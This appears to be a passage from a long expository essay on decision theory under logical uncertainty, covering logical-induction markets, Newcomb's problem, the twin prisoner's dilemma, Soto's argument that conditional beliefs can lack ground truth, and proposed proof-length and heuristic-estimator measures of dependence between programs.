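To see whether experience can do this, Demski considers repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box, up to $10 in the closed one and a perfect predictor. Some traders think that the contents of the closed box don't depend on the agent's choice, so that the degree is 0. Others think that they depend on it completely, so that the degree is 1. Let p be the market's probability that she takes only the closed box. The traders expect the following amounts:

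| p | Degree 0: closed box only | Degree 0: both boxes | Degree 1: closed box only | Degree 1: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

If the agent is certain to take both boxes, both groups of traders correctly expect her to get $1. If she is certain to take only the closed box, both correctly expect $10. So her winnings can show whether the degree is 0 or 1 only when the market is unsure what she will choose. At p = 0.5, the traders who believe in full dependence are exactly right whichever choice she makes, and the others are wrong by $5.

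Whether the better traders profit depends on how the market settles bets about the choice the agent didn't make. Suppose those bets stay open, and she takes only the closed box and finds $10. A market that gives most of its weight to a degree of 0 will then value the bets as if both boxes would have brought $11. The traders who bet on $1 lose their money, although no observation contradicts them. If the market instead refunds all bets on the untaken choice, they keep their winnings.

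Demski therefore favours refunds. But the usual conditional contracts respond to the kind of proof that causes the trouble at the bridge, so the method needs a new kind of contract that doesn't respond to such proofs. Demski had not constructed one, and thought it would probably still need a rule to keep the agent from being too sure of her own action.

### Judging advice by what it delivers

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an untaken action would have brought. Their agent faces a series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates what she will get. She counts as rational if she meets two conditions:

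- On average, in the long run, her estimates are no higher than her rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she has followed its advice often enough to show that it doesn't keep its promises. Its total shortfall on those tests must grow without limit.

One way to meet these conditions is to hold an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance from time to time, so that an early run of bad luck can't exclude it forever. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

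In the twin dilemma, dividing the payoffs by $1,001,000 gives about 0.999 for mutual cooperation and 0.001 for mutual defection. If exact copies run the same auction with the same history, the same hypothesis wins in both, so they always act alike. Each copy therefore gets 0.999 whenever a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.9 wins, but only 0.001 whenever one that recommends defecting wins. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an easily identified option yields at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent will come to average at least that amount. The copies must therefore cooperate in nearly every round. They don't need a value for q_C, and their tests coincide without anyone arranging it.

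Two agents who both meet the conditions but are not exact copies may test cooperation at different times. If a hypothesis predicts a payoff of 0.9 for cooperating, the actual payoff is 0 whenever the other agent defects, and both agents can end up with good reason to reject the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which each averages more than she could guarantee herself, which is $1,000 in the twin dilemma. These patterns include both constant cooperation and defecting in all but a tiny share of rounds. The conditions allow cooperation, which many standard learning methods rule out, but they don't determine how much one agent's choice should count as evidence about the other's.

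Oesterheld and colleagues have a good reason for leaving the rewards of untaken actions undefined. In one of their examples, an agent can take a sure 0.5 or an option that pays 1 if her program chooses the sure 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Whenever she takes the 0.5, it seems that she could have had 1, but the other option pays nothing if she chooses it. Their agent learns to take the 0.5. They also note that, to their knowledge, the literature on problems like Newcomb's had no formal account of where the required conditional probabilities come from.

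### Filling the gap from outside

Meulemans and colleagues supply those probabilities with what they call a conditional completion. If a model gives an action probability zero, they take a sequence of models that give it a small positive probability and approach the original model. They then use the limit of these models' conditional probabilities as the missing values.

Suppose that an agent and her twin are both certain to cooperate, so that q_C is 1 and q_D is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues use a series of models in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and let ε shrink to zero. In each model, the twin defects whenever the agent does, so q_D is 0, the degree is 1, and she does best to cooperate. One could instead let each player defect independently with probability ε. Then q_D tends to 1, the degree is 0, and defecting looks better. Since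 both series approach the same behaviour, in which both players cooperate, that behaviour can't determine which series to use. The two series differ in the same way as exploring together and exploring separately.

Meulemans and colleagues also show how an agent might learn about her twin without ever trying the other action. In their repeated game, she starts with a probability α that she and her twin are identical, and otherwise treats their policies as independent. Let m be the prior probability that a policy keeps defecting for as long as its opponent does. Each round in which both defect is some evidence that they are identical, since different agents would be less likely to keep matching. If α is greater than m/(1 + m), she eventually considers it more likely that they are identical than that their policies are independent. Both then begin to cooperate and continue to do so. If α is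 smaller, both defect forever.

If m is 0.2, for example, the threshold is about 0.17. An agent who starts with α at 0.25 will eventually cooperate, while one who starts at 0.1 never will, even if each is playing her exact copy and sees the same unbroken record of mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a world with two identical agents is simpler, taking about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. When they define an equilibrium that doesn't rest on each agent's private beliefs, they take the probabilities for untaken actions from a distribution they call "externally provided". This distribution may reflect known facts, such as genetic kinship or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself, but the agents' behaviour does not determine it.

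## Can two reasoners disagree about a degree without either being wrong?

If an agent's behaviour doesn't determine the probabilities for actions she never takes, two careful reasoners may assign different ones. One might put a degree of dependence at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, even though both have excellent records in mathematics. In a 2024 forum post, Martín Soto argued that this can happen without either making a mistake that anything could reveal.

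In Soto's example, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. Each has read the other's source code, but the two programs are about equally complex, so neither player can easily predict the other. Alice looks for clues and notices that Bob's program seems to defect whenever it hits an error, which makes defection slightly more likely. But the programs also have loops nested to the same depth, and the same training method may have produced both. These similarities make her more confident that the outputs match. If she follows EDT and is confident enough, she cooperates.

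Alice can check what each program returns once both have run, but her decision rests on what she believes Bob will do if she cooperates and what she believes he will do if she defects. Only one of those conditions will come true, so no one will be able to test the other belief.

### Agreement on everything that anyone checks

Soto supposes that each reasoner uses an internal model to predict facts of logic and mathematics, and that these predictions are eventually tested. If the two models gave different predictions, one reasoner would keep getting things wrong and would have to improve, so Soto expects capable reasoners to end up with nearly the same probabilities for these facts. But their models may still give different answers to questions that are never tested this way, such as what Bob's program would have returned if Alice's had returned something else.

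For an EDT agent the argument needs a qualification. Her q_C is the probability that both players cooperate divided by the probability that she does, and both of those are probabilities of claims that somebody can check. Two reasoners who agree exactly about every combination of outputs must therefore agree about q_C too, unless they are certain that Alice will defect. But they can agree almost exactly and still be far apart on q_C:

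| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability that Alice cooperates** | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Probability that both cooperate** | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| **q_C** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **q_D** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Degree** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The probabilities the two observers assign to any combination of outputs differ by at most 0.0006. But if cooperating requires a degree above 0.4, one observer would advise Alice to cooperate and the other to defect.

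If Alice had a 0.1% chance of cooperating in every round, she would cooperate about ten times in 10,000 rounds, and the record would slowly show which observer was closer. But if her chance in round n were 1/n², she would cooperate only about 1.6 times on average over an endless series of rounds, which is far too few to tell which observer was closer.

### What Soto means by "subjective"

All credences are subjective in the sense that they depend on what the believer has seen and thought about. Soto sets this sense aside as empty and uses a narrower one, in which a class of predictions is subjective if there is no ground truth to check all of them against. These predictions therefore depend partly on features of the reasoner that feedback may never shape.

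If two people disagree about how likely a remote digit of pi is to be 7, they can calculate the digits, and over many digits one of them will score better. Their beliefs are therefore not subjective in this sense. Soto also doesn't suggest that mathematics might be different in other universes.

Many "what if" questions about the physical world aren't subjective in this sense either, since the laws of physics determine an answer in principle. But no calculation answers whether Fermat's last theorem would be true if the second digit of pi were a 9, because nobody has settled how much mathematics to hold fixed. Someone who had seen a proof that a 9 there would refute the theorem would say the theorem would be false, while someone who hadn't might give it a 50% chance of being true.

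Soto's definition confuses a disagreement that gets no feedback with one in which neither side is wrong. A claim can be true or false even if nobody will ever test it, such as a claim about how many leaves fell in some forest on a particular day in 1500. Two people who disagree about the number will get no feedback, but at least one of them is wrong. Missing feedback therefore explains why a disagreement can last, but to show that neither side is mistaken, one must also show that there is no fact for them to be mistaken about.

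A mathematical result helps to show which parts of two models must agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that her latent is a function of the other's, whatever latent the other uses. Their answer has two conditions:

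- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, the separate parts of the observations tell one nothing more about each other. (The theorem assumes that the other agent's latent meets this condition too.)
- **Redundancy:** each part of the observations is enough on its own to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. It can be measured from any large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, knowing the details of one chunk doesn't help predict the details of another.

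Suppose the agents observe two batches of 1,000 program pairs and record which pairs match. If the match rate isn't close to one half, either batch will almost certainly show whether most pairs match. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any latent that accounts for what the batches have in common must contain that information, so both agents' models will include it. But neither batch determines an opinion about a condition that never comes true. Such an opinion therefore fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents share it, though they might for some other reason.

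### The commitment that Alice never makes

Soto describes how such a disagreement could leave both players worse off. Alice is considering a commitment that she thinks might encourage cooperation. She asks herself how likely Bob would be to make the same commitment if she made it. Using her methods, she has found a few regularities in Bob's program that went with a bad reaction in other programs, so she decides against making the commitment.

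Bob notices that Alice might make the commitment and predicts, using his own methods, that he would reciprocate if she did. He is surprised when she doesn't, and they fail to cooperate. Because Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested. Neither player has a reason to change methods, so the same thing could happen every time they meet.

Talking might not help. Suppose Alice says, "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob has now learned the mathematical fact that her program produces this sentence in this situation. He still has to judge what the program would do if he said "coconut", and his methods may give a different answer from hers. They also can't easily avoid this problem by rewriting themselves to cooperate when they can prove the other will, as FairBot does, because each would first have to judge how the other would respond to the rewriting, which is another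 conditional question.

The case shows convincingly that feedback can be missing, but it is less convincing as a case in which nobody is wrong. If Bob's program takes Alice's source code as an input, one can write a version of her code that includes the commitment and run Bob's program on it. The result is an ordinary mathematical fact, and if Bob's program reciprocates, Alice's prediction was false, even though she never had the computing power or the occasion to find out. There is no such fact only if the question is what Bob's program would do if Alice's actual program, on its actual input, had returned something that it doesn't return.

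The difference matters in practice because some bargaining schemes need the checkable kind of answer. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, covers changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. Existing results on when agents would agree to such changes assume that each agent can verify exactly how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. Without this verification, an agent might worry that the other will demand more once it knows that conflict will be less damaging.

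The agenda includes the open question of whether some schemes can do without this assumption. In one candidate scheme, an agent hands its decisions to a successor that cares slightly more about a new, substitute goal, so that any threats target that goal. The other side might then only have to verify that the successor has the goal, which is a fact about an actual program.

### Staying stuck for ever

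Soto says both stories are easy to formalise with logical inductors. With suitable starting weights on their traders, the inductors stay in the uncooperative pattern forever, even as their beliefs about actual mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

Logical induction readily allows such weights. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) restate the algorithm and let the traders start with any amounts of money with a finite total. Alice's market could therefore give $1,000 to a trader who expects Bob to react badly and one cent to a trader who expects him to reciprocate, while Bob's market does the reverse. Because Alice never commits, these traders keep their money as long as they bet sensibly on everything else, like the rich trader in Garrabrant's choice between $5 and $10.

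Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh design a market for claims that no single observation can confirm or refute, such as the claim that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. Whoever holds a share in this claim must let an opponent name some numbers and then produce a larger pair for each. Anyone can check the result by calculation.

This method breaks a difficult sentence down into easy ones. But "if Alice's program makes the commitment, Bob's program reciprocates" is already built from easy sentences, which can be settled by running both programs. In ordinary logic, the whole sentence is true whenever Alice's program doesn't make the commitment, so a share in it then pays $1 whatever Bob is like. Alice needs a sentence that expresses her question, and a better way of settling sentences doesn't give her one.

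### Reasons to expect agreement

Soto does not conclude that capable reasoners will usually disagree. An agent who is still deciding doesn't know which condition will come true, so she applies the same methods to all of them. When one does, the feedback improves a method she also used on the others. If Alice's way of reading code has worked well on a thousand programs whose outputs she later saw, she has some reason to trust it on one whose output she won't see.

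The strength of this reason depends on the reasoner. A person with a limited memory probably can't keep separate methods for conditions that come true and conditions that don't, but a logical inductor can, because some of its traders, like those that worried Benson-Tilsen, predict well only when the market will test them.

The number of untested conditions can also grow much faster than the number of tests. An agent designing a commitment with ten optional clauses can choose among 1,024 versions, but she will learn how others respond to only one. Soto notes that as programs become more complex, the possible interactions between them may grow exponentially while the observations do not, so feedback supports a shrinking share of the agent's conditional beliefs.

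Another reason for optimism is that there may be a fairly small core of efficient methods for predicting mathematics up to a given level of complexity. If every powerful reasoner found this core, they would all give the same answers to the conditional questions that matter in practice. Soto doubts that the core has a clear boundary, and expects further methods to keep improving predictions gradually. In a logical inductor, new successful traders keep appearing forever, and some of their conditional bets differ from those of the old ones. But Soto thinks all capable reasoners will share enough methods to start cooperating. For instance, most would presumably treat remote digits of pi as random and expect a near-copy to act as they do.

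Wentworth and Lorell list evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide the world much as adults do. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can recognise, and researchers have had some success in joining parts of different networks. This evidence favours Soto's optimism only indirectly, because babies and networks get a great deal of feedback from words and images, while an untested conditional gives none.

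Evolution or competition might also favour reasoners whose conditional beliefs help them cooperate. Soto replies that this would mostly favour beliefs that help in dealings between agents who can affect each other, and that those beliefs might not carry over to agents too far apart to interact. Soto's personal judgement, not derived from a model, is that superintelligent agents have about a 20% chance of failing to coordinate for this reason. Soto assumes that coordinating is their only aim and leaves out other obstacles, such as a race to make commitments first.

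### Averaging two opinions

In a follow-up post, based partly on ideas developed with Johannes Treutlein, Soto asks what two agents should do when they discover they disagree. Two new agents, A and B, follow EDT and have formed a coalition. They are deciding whether to take an action that has a small downside for them, and they want a third agent, C, to do something in return. C is too complex for them to predict by calculation. A thinks C is 90% likely to do it if they act and 30% likely if they don't. B thinks their action hardly changes how likely C is to do it.

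They could look for another action on which they agree, but that avoids the question. They could also average their numbers. Suppose B's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.45, C's help is worth 10 to the coalition, and acting costs 3. Suppose also that before they discussed it, A thought the coalition 10% likely to act and B thought it 90% likely. They can average in at least two ways:

| | If they act | If they don't | Degree | Expected gain from acting |
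|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's view** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| **B's view** | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| **Average of the conditional probabilities** | 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| **Average of the probabilities of each combination** | 0.54 | 0.315 | 0.225 | −0.75 |

They should act according to one average but not according to the other. The second average gives more weight to B's opinion about what happens if they act, because B thought it more likely that they would. Neither way of averaging is more natural than the other.

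Another objection to averaging comes from Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that combining credences alone leaves out the evidence that produced them. Suppose two people start at 50% and each moves to 70%. If they saw the same piece of evidence, they should stay at 70% after comparing notes. If each saw an independent piece, their evidence together supports about 84%, but the average is still 70%.

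A and B could therefore compare what each has noticed about C. The comparison Soto considers also covers their methods and the groups of similar cases from which they got their numbers. They would then have to decide how much credit each method deserves.

### Scoring the methods, or merging them

Soto's preferred remedy is to go further and test the methods themselves. A and B can't find out directly which of them is right about C, but they can apply their methods to other mathematics, score the results, and trust whichever method does better on C. With logical inductors, they would take the most successful traders from both markets and combine their bets.

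One weakness, as Soto points out, is that a trader's success depends on its competition. Suppose certain claims are true 90% of the time. In A's market they cost 50 cents, and a crude trader that values them at 70 cents makes an average profit of 40 cents a share. In B's market they already cost 88 cents, so a trader that values them at exactly 90 cents makes only 2 cents a share and scores lower than the crude trader, despite being more accurate.

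To avoid this, A and B could run a single inductor from the start. It would contain both sets of traders, average their starting weights, and use every mathematical fact either agent had observed. The traders would then compete directly. This takes far more computation, so Soto thinks scoring the traders separately may be good enough if A and B have specialised in largely unrelated parts of mathematics.

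Merging two ideal inductors adds no new traders, because the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give already includes every efficient trader. If the two inductors have observed the same theorems, merging them changes only how much money each trader starts with.

The result of merging therefore depends on which bets the market settles. Suppose the coalition faces many agents like C and sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't. If those agents respond 90% of the time when the coalition acts, traders who share B's view lose money, and the price moves to 90 cents however much influence each group of traders had at the start. The merged market then finds a right answer, though each original market would eventually have found it alone. If the coalition never acts, the market refunds every bet on what would happen if it did, so A and B agree on a number without finding a right answer. The price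 might stay at 70 cents if the two groups of traders start with equal influence, or at 80 cents if those who share A's view start with three times as much.

By scoring the methods on other mathematics, the reasoners can do better than an arbitrary compromise, because a method with a better record usually deserves more trust. But two methods can do equally well on all the mathematics that anyone checks and still disagree about C. Soto accepts that scoring relies on methods generalising well from tested cases to untested ones, and thinks it is probably the best anyone can hope for, but leaves a small chance that some objective standard exists.

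Merging can also remove the link that A and B wanted to measure. The merged inductor learns from everything either agent has observed, so it may work out what C does. Under EDT, their action is then no evidence about C. Soto mentions a harder version of this problem, in which the only way to learn a good method for comparing two possibilities also reveals that one of them is false.

### The twins who disagree

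A commenter asked Soto for a worked example, preferably a twin prisoner's dilemma between players who are close but not identical copies. One player would initially think that they are probably correlated, the other that they probably are not, and both would want to reflect before deciding. Soto replied that a disagreement about a third agent is simpler, because the twins are asking slightly different questions. Each twin wants to know how likely the other is to cooperate if she herself does.

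The two questions can have different answers even when the players have the same beliefs. Suppose both think it 10% likely that both cooperate, 40% likely that only the second player does, and 50% likely that neither does. If the first player cooperates, the second certainly does too, and if she defects, the second cooperates with probability 4/9. Her degree is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.56. If the second player cooperates, the first does too with probability 0.2, and if the second defects, the first certainly defects, so the second player's degree is 0.2. If cooperating requires a degree above 0.4, then under EDT the first player should cooperate and the second should defect.

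In the case the commenter asked for, the players' choices also depend on how they weight their opinions when they merge them. Suppose each player has an even chance of cooperating, and the first thinks they are 90% likely to match while the second thinks they are 60% likely to. Their degrees of dependence are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first cooperates and the second defects. If they merge their opinions with equal weight, they get 75% and a degree of 0.5, and both cooperate. If the second player's opinion counts three times as much, they get 67.5% and a degree of 0.35, and both defect.

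Either way, both players now make the same choice, because they are acting on the same number. The merged figure described two programs that might reach different decisions, so it became too low once both players agreed to follow it. With the second set of weights they get $400,000 each, even though their agreement had linked their choices closely enough to earn them $1,000,000.

### Setting up a correlation

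Vladimir Nesov's reply to Soto starts from this possibility. Nesov holds that agents can set up correlations as well as find them, and that doing so should be part of how an agent tries to influence others from a distance. An agent A can't easily influence a computation C by acting if C isn't already responding to A. But C may be responding to some other computation, D. If A also lets D's output guide its actions, D influences both A and C and so coordinates them. Nesov calls such a computation a contract, or an adjudicator if it is itself an agent that takes account of their circumstances.

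In the simplest case, D returns either "cooperate" or "defect", and A and C both do whatever it returns, so their choices match. Each needs to know about D but doesn't need to understand the other's full program. Nesov adds that the arrangement can work even if A learns what C does, because it depends on D's uncertainty about A and C, not on A's uncertainty.

The proposal replaces some of the disputed beliefs with ones that A can check. The question "Would C have done something else if I had?" may have no answer, but "Does C follow D?" is about C's actual program. If A can read that program, two reasoners who disagree about whether C follows D can settle it by examining the code.

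Some conditional beliefs remain, though. A still has to decide whether following D is worthwhile. If D is an adjudicator whose decisions depend on who follows it, A must judge what D would decide if A did and didn't follow it. If C could follow any of several contracts and hasn't yet chosen one, A must also judge whether its own choice is evidence about C's, which is the kind of question A and B disagreed on.

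## Can dependence be measured without reference to anyone's ignorance?

If the degree of dependence between two programs were a property of the programs, like their length, reasoners who disagreed about it could settle the matter. An agent who had already run both programs could also measure it. Her probabilities for the outputs would all be 0 or 1, but knowing the outputs would not change which steps the two calculations share.

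*Operationalizing FDT* proposes such a measure, a test for dependence that works when the agent already knows every fact involved. The test is meant to help her draw the graph of dependences that FDT relies on. The post also suggests that she go back to an earlier stage of a logical inductor.

### Causes among mathematical facts

The post starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others. In Newcomb's problem, "my algorithm takes only the closed box" causes "the predictor fills the closed box", not the other way round. The post proposes to define such causes by conditional independence, which statisticians use to find ordinary causes. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third, neither is evidence about the other. Wet pavements and crowded buses go together because rain produces both, but for someone who already knows whether it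 is raining, wet pavements are no further evidence about the buses.

Such patterns don't always show which variable causes which. The same pattern would appear if wet pavements caused rain and rain filled the buses. The post acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same pattern, but argues that real graphs contain enough other variables to rule out most mistakes. In practice, the agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks whether the facts show the independences it implies, and revises it if they don't. According to the post, a full formalisation would not rely on a guess.

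The agent evaluates an action on the finished graph by forgetting every fact that depends on the action, cutting the links that lead into it, and conditioning on having taken it. The forgetting matters in Parfit's hitchhiker. A predictor rescues a stranded traveller only if she will pay 1 once she reaches town, and the rescue is worth 1,000 to her. If she is already in town and holds that fact fixed, she has no reason to pay. If she forgets it, she compares 999 for paying with 0 for not paying, so she pays.

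In a different case, cutting the links changes what the agent does. Early in life, she proves that she will either burn $10 or die soon, but not both. Burning the money does not cause her to survive. She keeps the $10 if she cuts the links into her action and burns it if she leaves them in place. The post leaves open which choice is right.

The forgetting also brings back a kind of ignorance. An agent who knows everything may be able to draw the graph, but to use it she has to replace her knowledge of what the other program returns with probabilities. A test of dependence that doesn't use probabilities would at least let her keep the graph while she forgets the values.

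### How much shorter is a joint description?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string X, written K(X), is the length of the shortest program that prints X on a fixed universal machine. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

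The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the length saved by describing them together:

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y).

If X and Y are copies of the same million-bit record of coin tosses, describing either one takes about a million bits, and so does describing both together, which saves about a million bits over describing them separately. If they record separate tosses, describing both together takes about two million bits and saves almost nothing. Both strings are fixed and nobody has to be uncertain about them, so an agent who knew all logic could use this measure too.

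But this measure is useless for the outputs of two programs in the twin dilemma. Each output is a single bit, "cooperate" or "defect", and a tiny program can print any pair, so the saving can't exceed a few bits, however closely one program depends on the other. No measure that uses only the two outputs could do better, because they can match by accident.

Longer records of outputs don't help much either. A short program can print the first million outputs of program A, which looks up very remote digits of pi and cooperates when the digit is odd. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so by this measure the record is almost as orderly as a million zeros. But A and B had a degree of 0.8 because no efficient method could predict those digits. One could restrict the measure to programs that finish within a time limit, but the saving would then depend on the limit, just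 as the market's degrees depended on what its traders could compute.

### Shared lines of proof

The post applies the same idea to proofs. A program's answer may be one bit long, but a proof that the program returns it can be very long. Let L(X) be the length of the shortest proof of X. Two facts are dependent, on this definition, if

L(X) + L(Y) − L(X and Y)

is greater than zero. Informally, the post says, a proof of one fact then helps in writing a proof of the other.

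Suppose the shortest proof that the agent's program cooperates has 1,000 lines, and so does the shortest proof that the other player's program cooperates, but a single proof of both has only 1,100 lines. Proving both together saves 900 lines. The simplest explanation is that both programs use the same subroutine, that it takes 900 lines to establish the subroutine's result, and that each program then needs 100 more lines of proof.

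By these numbers, the two facts are also conditionally independent given the subroutine's result. Starting from that result, proving each fact takes 100 more lines and proving both takes 200, so a joint proof is no shorter than two separate proofs combined. The subroutine accounts for the whole link between the programs, as rain does for the pavements and the buses.

This measure has advantages over comparing outputs or counting shared code. A program that always cooperates has a proof only a few lines long, which has almost nothing in common with the proof for the agent's program, so the measure doesn't count an accidental match in output as dependence. It also excludes a shared subroutine that runs without affecting the answer, because the shortest proof leaves it out.

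### What the saved lines leave out

Now suppose the other program does the opposite of what the shared subroutine recommends. It defects, and the proof that it defects uses the same 900 lines. The saving is unchanged, although the degree of dependence has gone from 1 to −1.

A commenter on the post raises a similar objection. Two facts are probabilistically negatively dependent if P(X and Y) is less than P(X) × P(Y), but the proof test seems to detect only positive dependence. The reply is that a proof of X can't make Y harder to prove. The two proofs can always be written one after the other, so a joint proof never needs to be longer than both proofs combined, plus a few symbols to join them.

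The reply is right about proofs, but it isn't enough for a decision theory. Only true statements have proofs (assuming the axioms are sound), so the measure compares only what the two programs actually do. An agent who learns only that the two facts share 900 lines of proof can't tell whether, if she changed her choice, the other program would match it or do the opposite.

The size of the saving isn't a probability either, and dividing it by the length of a proof doesn't make it one. The 900 shared lines are 0.9 of the 1,000 lines in one proof but about 0.82 of the 1,100 lines in the joint proof, and either ratio could equally be used as the degree of dependence. If cooperating were worthwhile only when the degree was above 0.85, an agent using the first ratio would cooperate and an agent using the second would not.

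Programs A and B show how far a saving can be from a degree. B finds the same digit of pi as A and the next digit too, and reverses A's answer for certain values of the next digit. The usual methods of calculating pi produce both digits almost as cheaply as one, so a joint proof saves nearly the whole of A's proof whichever values those are:

| Values of the next digit for which B reverses A's answer | Degree under logical induction | Lines saved |
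|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Nearly all of A's proof |
| 0 or 1 | 0.6 | Nearly all of A's proof |
| Any five values | 0 | Nearly all of A's proof |
| Any value except 0 | −0.8 | Nearly all of A's proof |

The saving correctly detects that, in every row, B's answer depends completely on A's once the next digit is fixed. But it doesn't show how often B follows A's answer and how often B reverses it.

Even with everything fixed, the measure can indicate dependence where there is none. Suppose the other program takes a majority vote among three subroutines, S, T and U, all of which in fact recommend cooperating. The agent's program returns whatever S recommends. Proving what S recommends takes 900 lines, and proving what T or U recommends takes 500 lines each. The shortest proof that the other program cooperates uses T and U and has 1,000 lines. A joint proof about both programs already contains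 the 900 lines about S, so it needs only 500 more, about either T or U. It therefore has 1,400 lines, 500 fewer than the 1,900 in two separate proofs. Yet the other program would still have cooperated if S had recommended defecting, because T and U would have outvoted S, so the degree of dependence is 0.

The saving also depends on the language of the proofs. If a proof system takes the shared subroutine's result as an axiom, a proof can cite it in one line. In the original example, each fact then has a proof of 101 lines and both together have one of 201, so the saving falls from 900 lines to 1, even though the programs are the same. Kolmogorov complexity is a little more stable, because switching to another universal machine changes it by at most a fixed amount for all strings. That amount hardly matters for very long strings, but for a given pair of programs it can be larger than the saving.

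No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general either. If one could, a search program could use it to find and print a string with a complexity above a million bits. But the search program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would have to be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. The shortest proof of a fact is easier to find in principle, since anyone who has a proof of 1,000 lines can check every shorter text. But the number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length, so in practice an agent has to compare the shortest proofs she knows. If there is a 50-line proof she hasn't found, her measure of dependence partly reflects her logical ignorance.

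### Would different source code break the link?

Measuring dependence by the lengths of proofs involves no comparison with a case where the agent acts differently. Another definition, from forum debates about FDT, makes such a comparison by changing the agent's source code. Under this definition, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that no choice of source code for the agent could break.

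A predictor in Newcomb's problem might go only by eye colour, because 99% of brown-eyed people take only the closed box. If a designer gives a brown-eyed agent code that takes both boxes, this predictor still expects her to take only the closed one, so the correlation between its prediction and her choice breaks. A predictor who simulates the agent would run the new code and change its prediction. How each predictor would respond to the new code is a question about actual programs, as is how Bob would respond to Alice's commitment. An agent who knew all logic could therefore answer these questions without counterpossibles.

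The definition could even produce fractional degrees of dependence. Suppose another program reads the agent's code and decides how to respond. It cooperates with 95% of the candidate programs that cooperate and with 15% of those that defect, which gives a degree of 0.8. But somebody has to choose the candidates, and the degree would probably be lower if the list contained more programs that are hard to analyse.

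Critics object that the definition adds nothing to the original one, which requires two systems to compute the same function. They are right about the example that supporters of the new definition offer, in which a predictor never sees the agent's code and judges only by her past behaviour, perhaps by checking whether she took only the closed box in more than half of 100 earlier games. The same decision function produced those earlier choices, so the prediction already depends on that function in the original sense.

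A more serious objection to defining dependence by changes to an agent's code is that an FDT agent chooses only her code's output. Imagine a judge who rewards only agents that pick an option because it comes first in the alphabet. An agent who picks that option for another reason gets nothing. Code that chose alphabetically would earn her the reward, but no output of her present code would. The definition therefore includes dependence that she can't use when she chooses.

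Measuring dependence by changing the agent's code also misses the dependence that FDT was designed to capture. If an agent and a distant twin happen to run the same program, changing the agent's code doesn't change the twin's, so the degree of dependence is 0. One can restore the link by supposing that both programs change together, but that brings back the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares faced the same problem when they considered letting an FDT agent imagine running a different program.

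### Arguments that fall short of proof

The post *Operationalizing FDT* suggests comparing heuristic arguments instead of proofs, because people often become very confident of a mathematical claim without a proof. This would extend the measure to claims that nobody can prove, but it requires a precise account of what a heuristic argument is.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to find such an account. Much informal reasoning in mathematics follows the rule that someone with probabilities for X and Y, but no information about how they are related, should multiply them to get a provisional probability that both are true. For example, about one in every ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to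 N.

Further arguments can overturn the presumption. When x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, until someone notices that one number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair.

A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it, even an empty one, and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Estimates should respect proofs, and they should not depend on irrelevant arguments or on the order or repetition of arguments. The estimator should also treat quantities as independent when no argument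 connects them. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

One of their examples is a small circuit with three random input bits. It outputs 1 exactly when two gates inside it have different outputs. Treating the gates as independent puts the probability of a difference at 30/64, or about 47%. But the gates share an input, and taking full account of that connection lowers the probability to its true value of 25%.

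A good estimator could treat A and B in the same way. With no argument connecting them, it would assign a probability of 0.5 that each program cooperates and 0.25 that both do, so the degree would be 0. An argument that B reverses A's answer only when the next digit is 0 would raise the probability that both cooperate to 0.45 and the degree to 0.8. An argument that B reverses the answer for every digit except 0 would instead lower the probability to 0.05 and the degree to −0.8. Unlike a count of saved lines, these figures have a sign, and an agent can use them to calculate expected utility.

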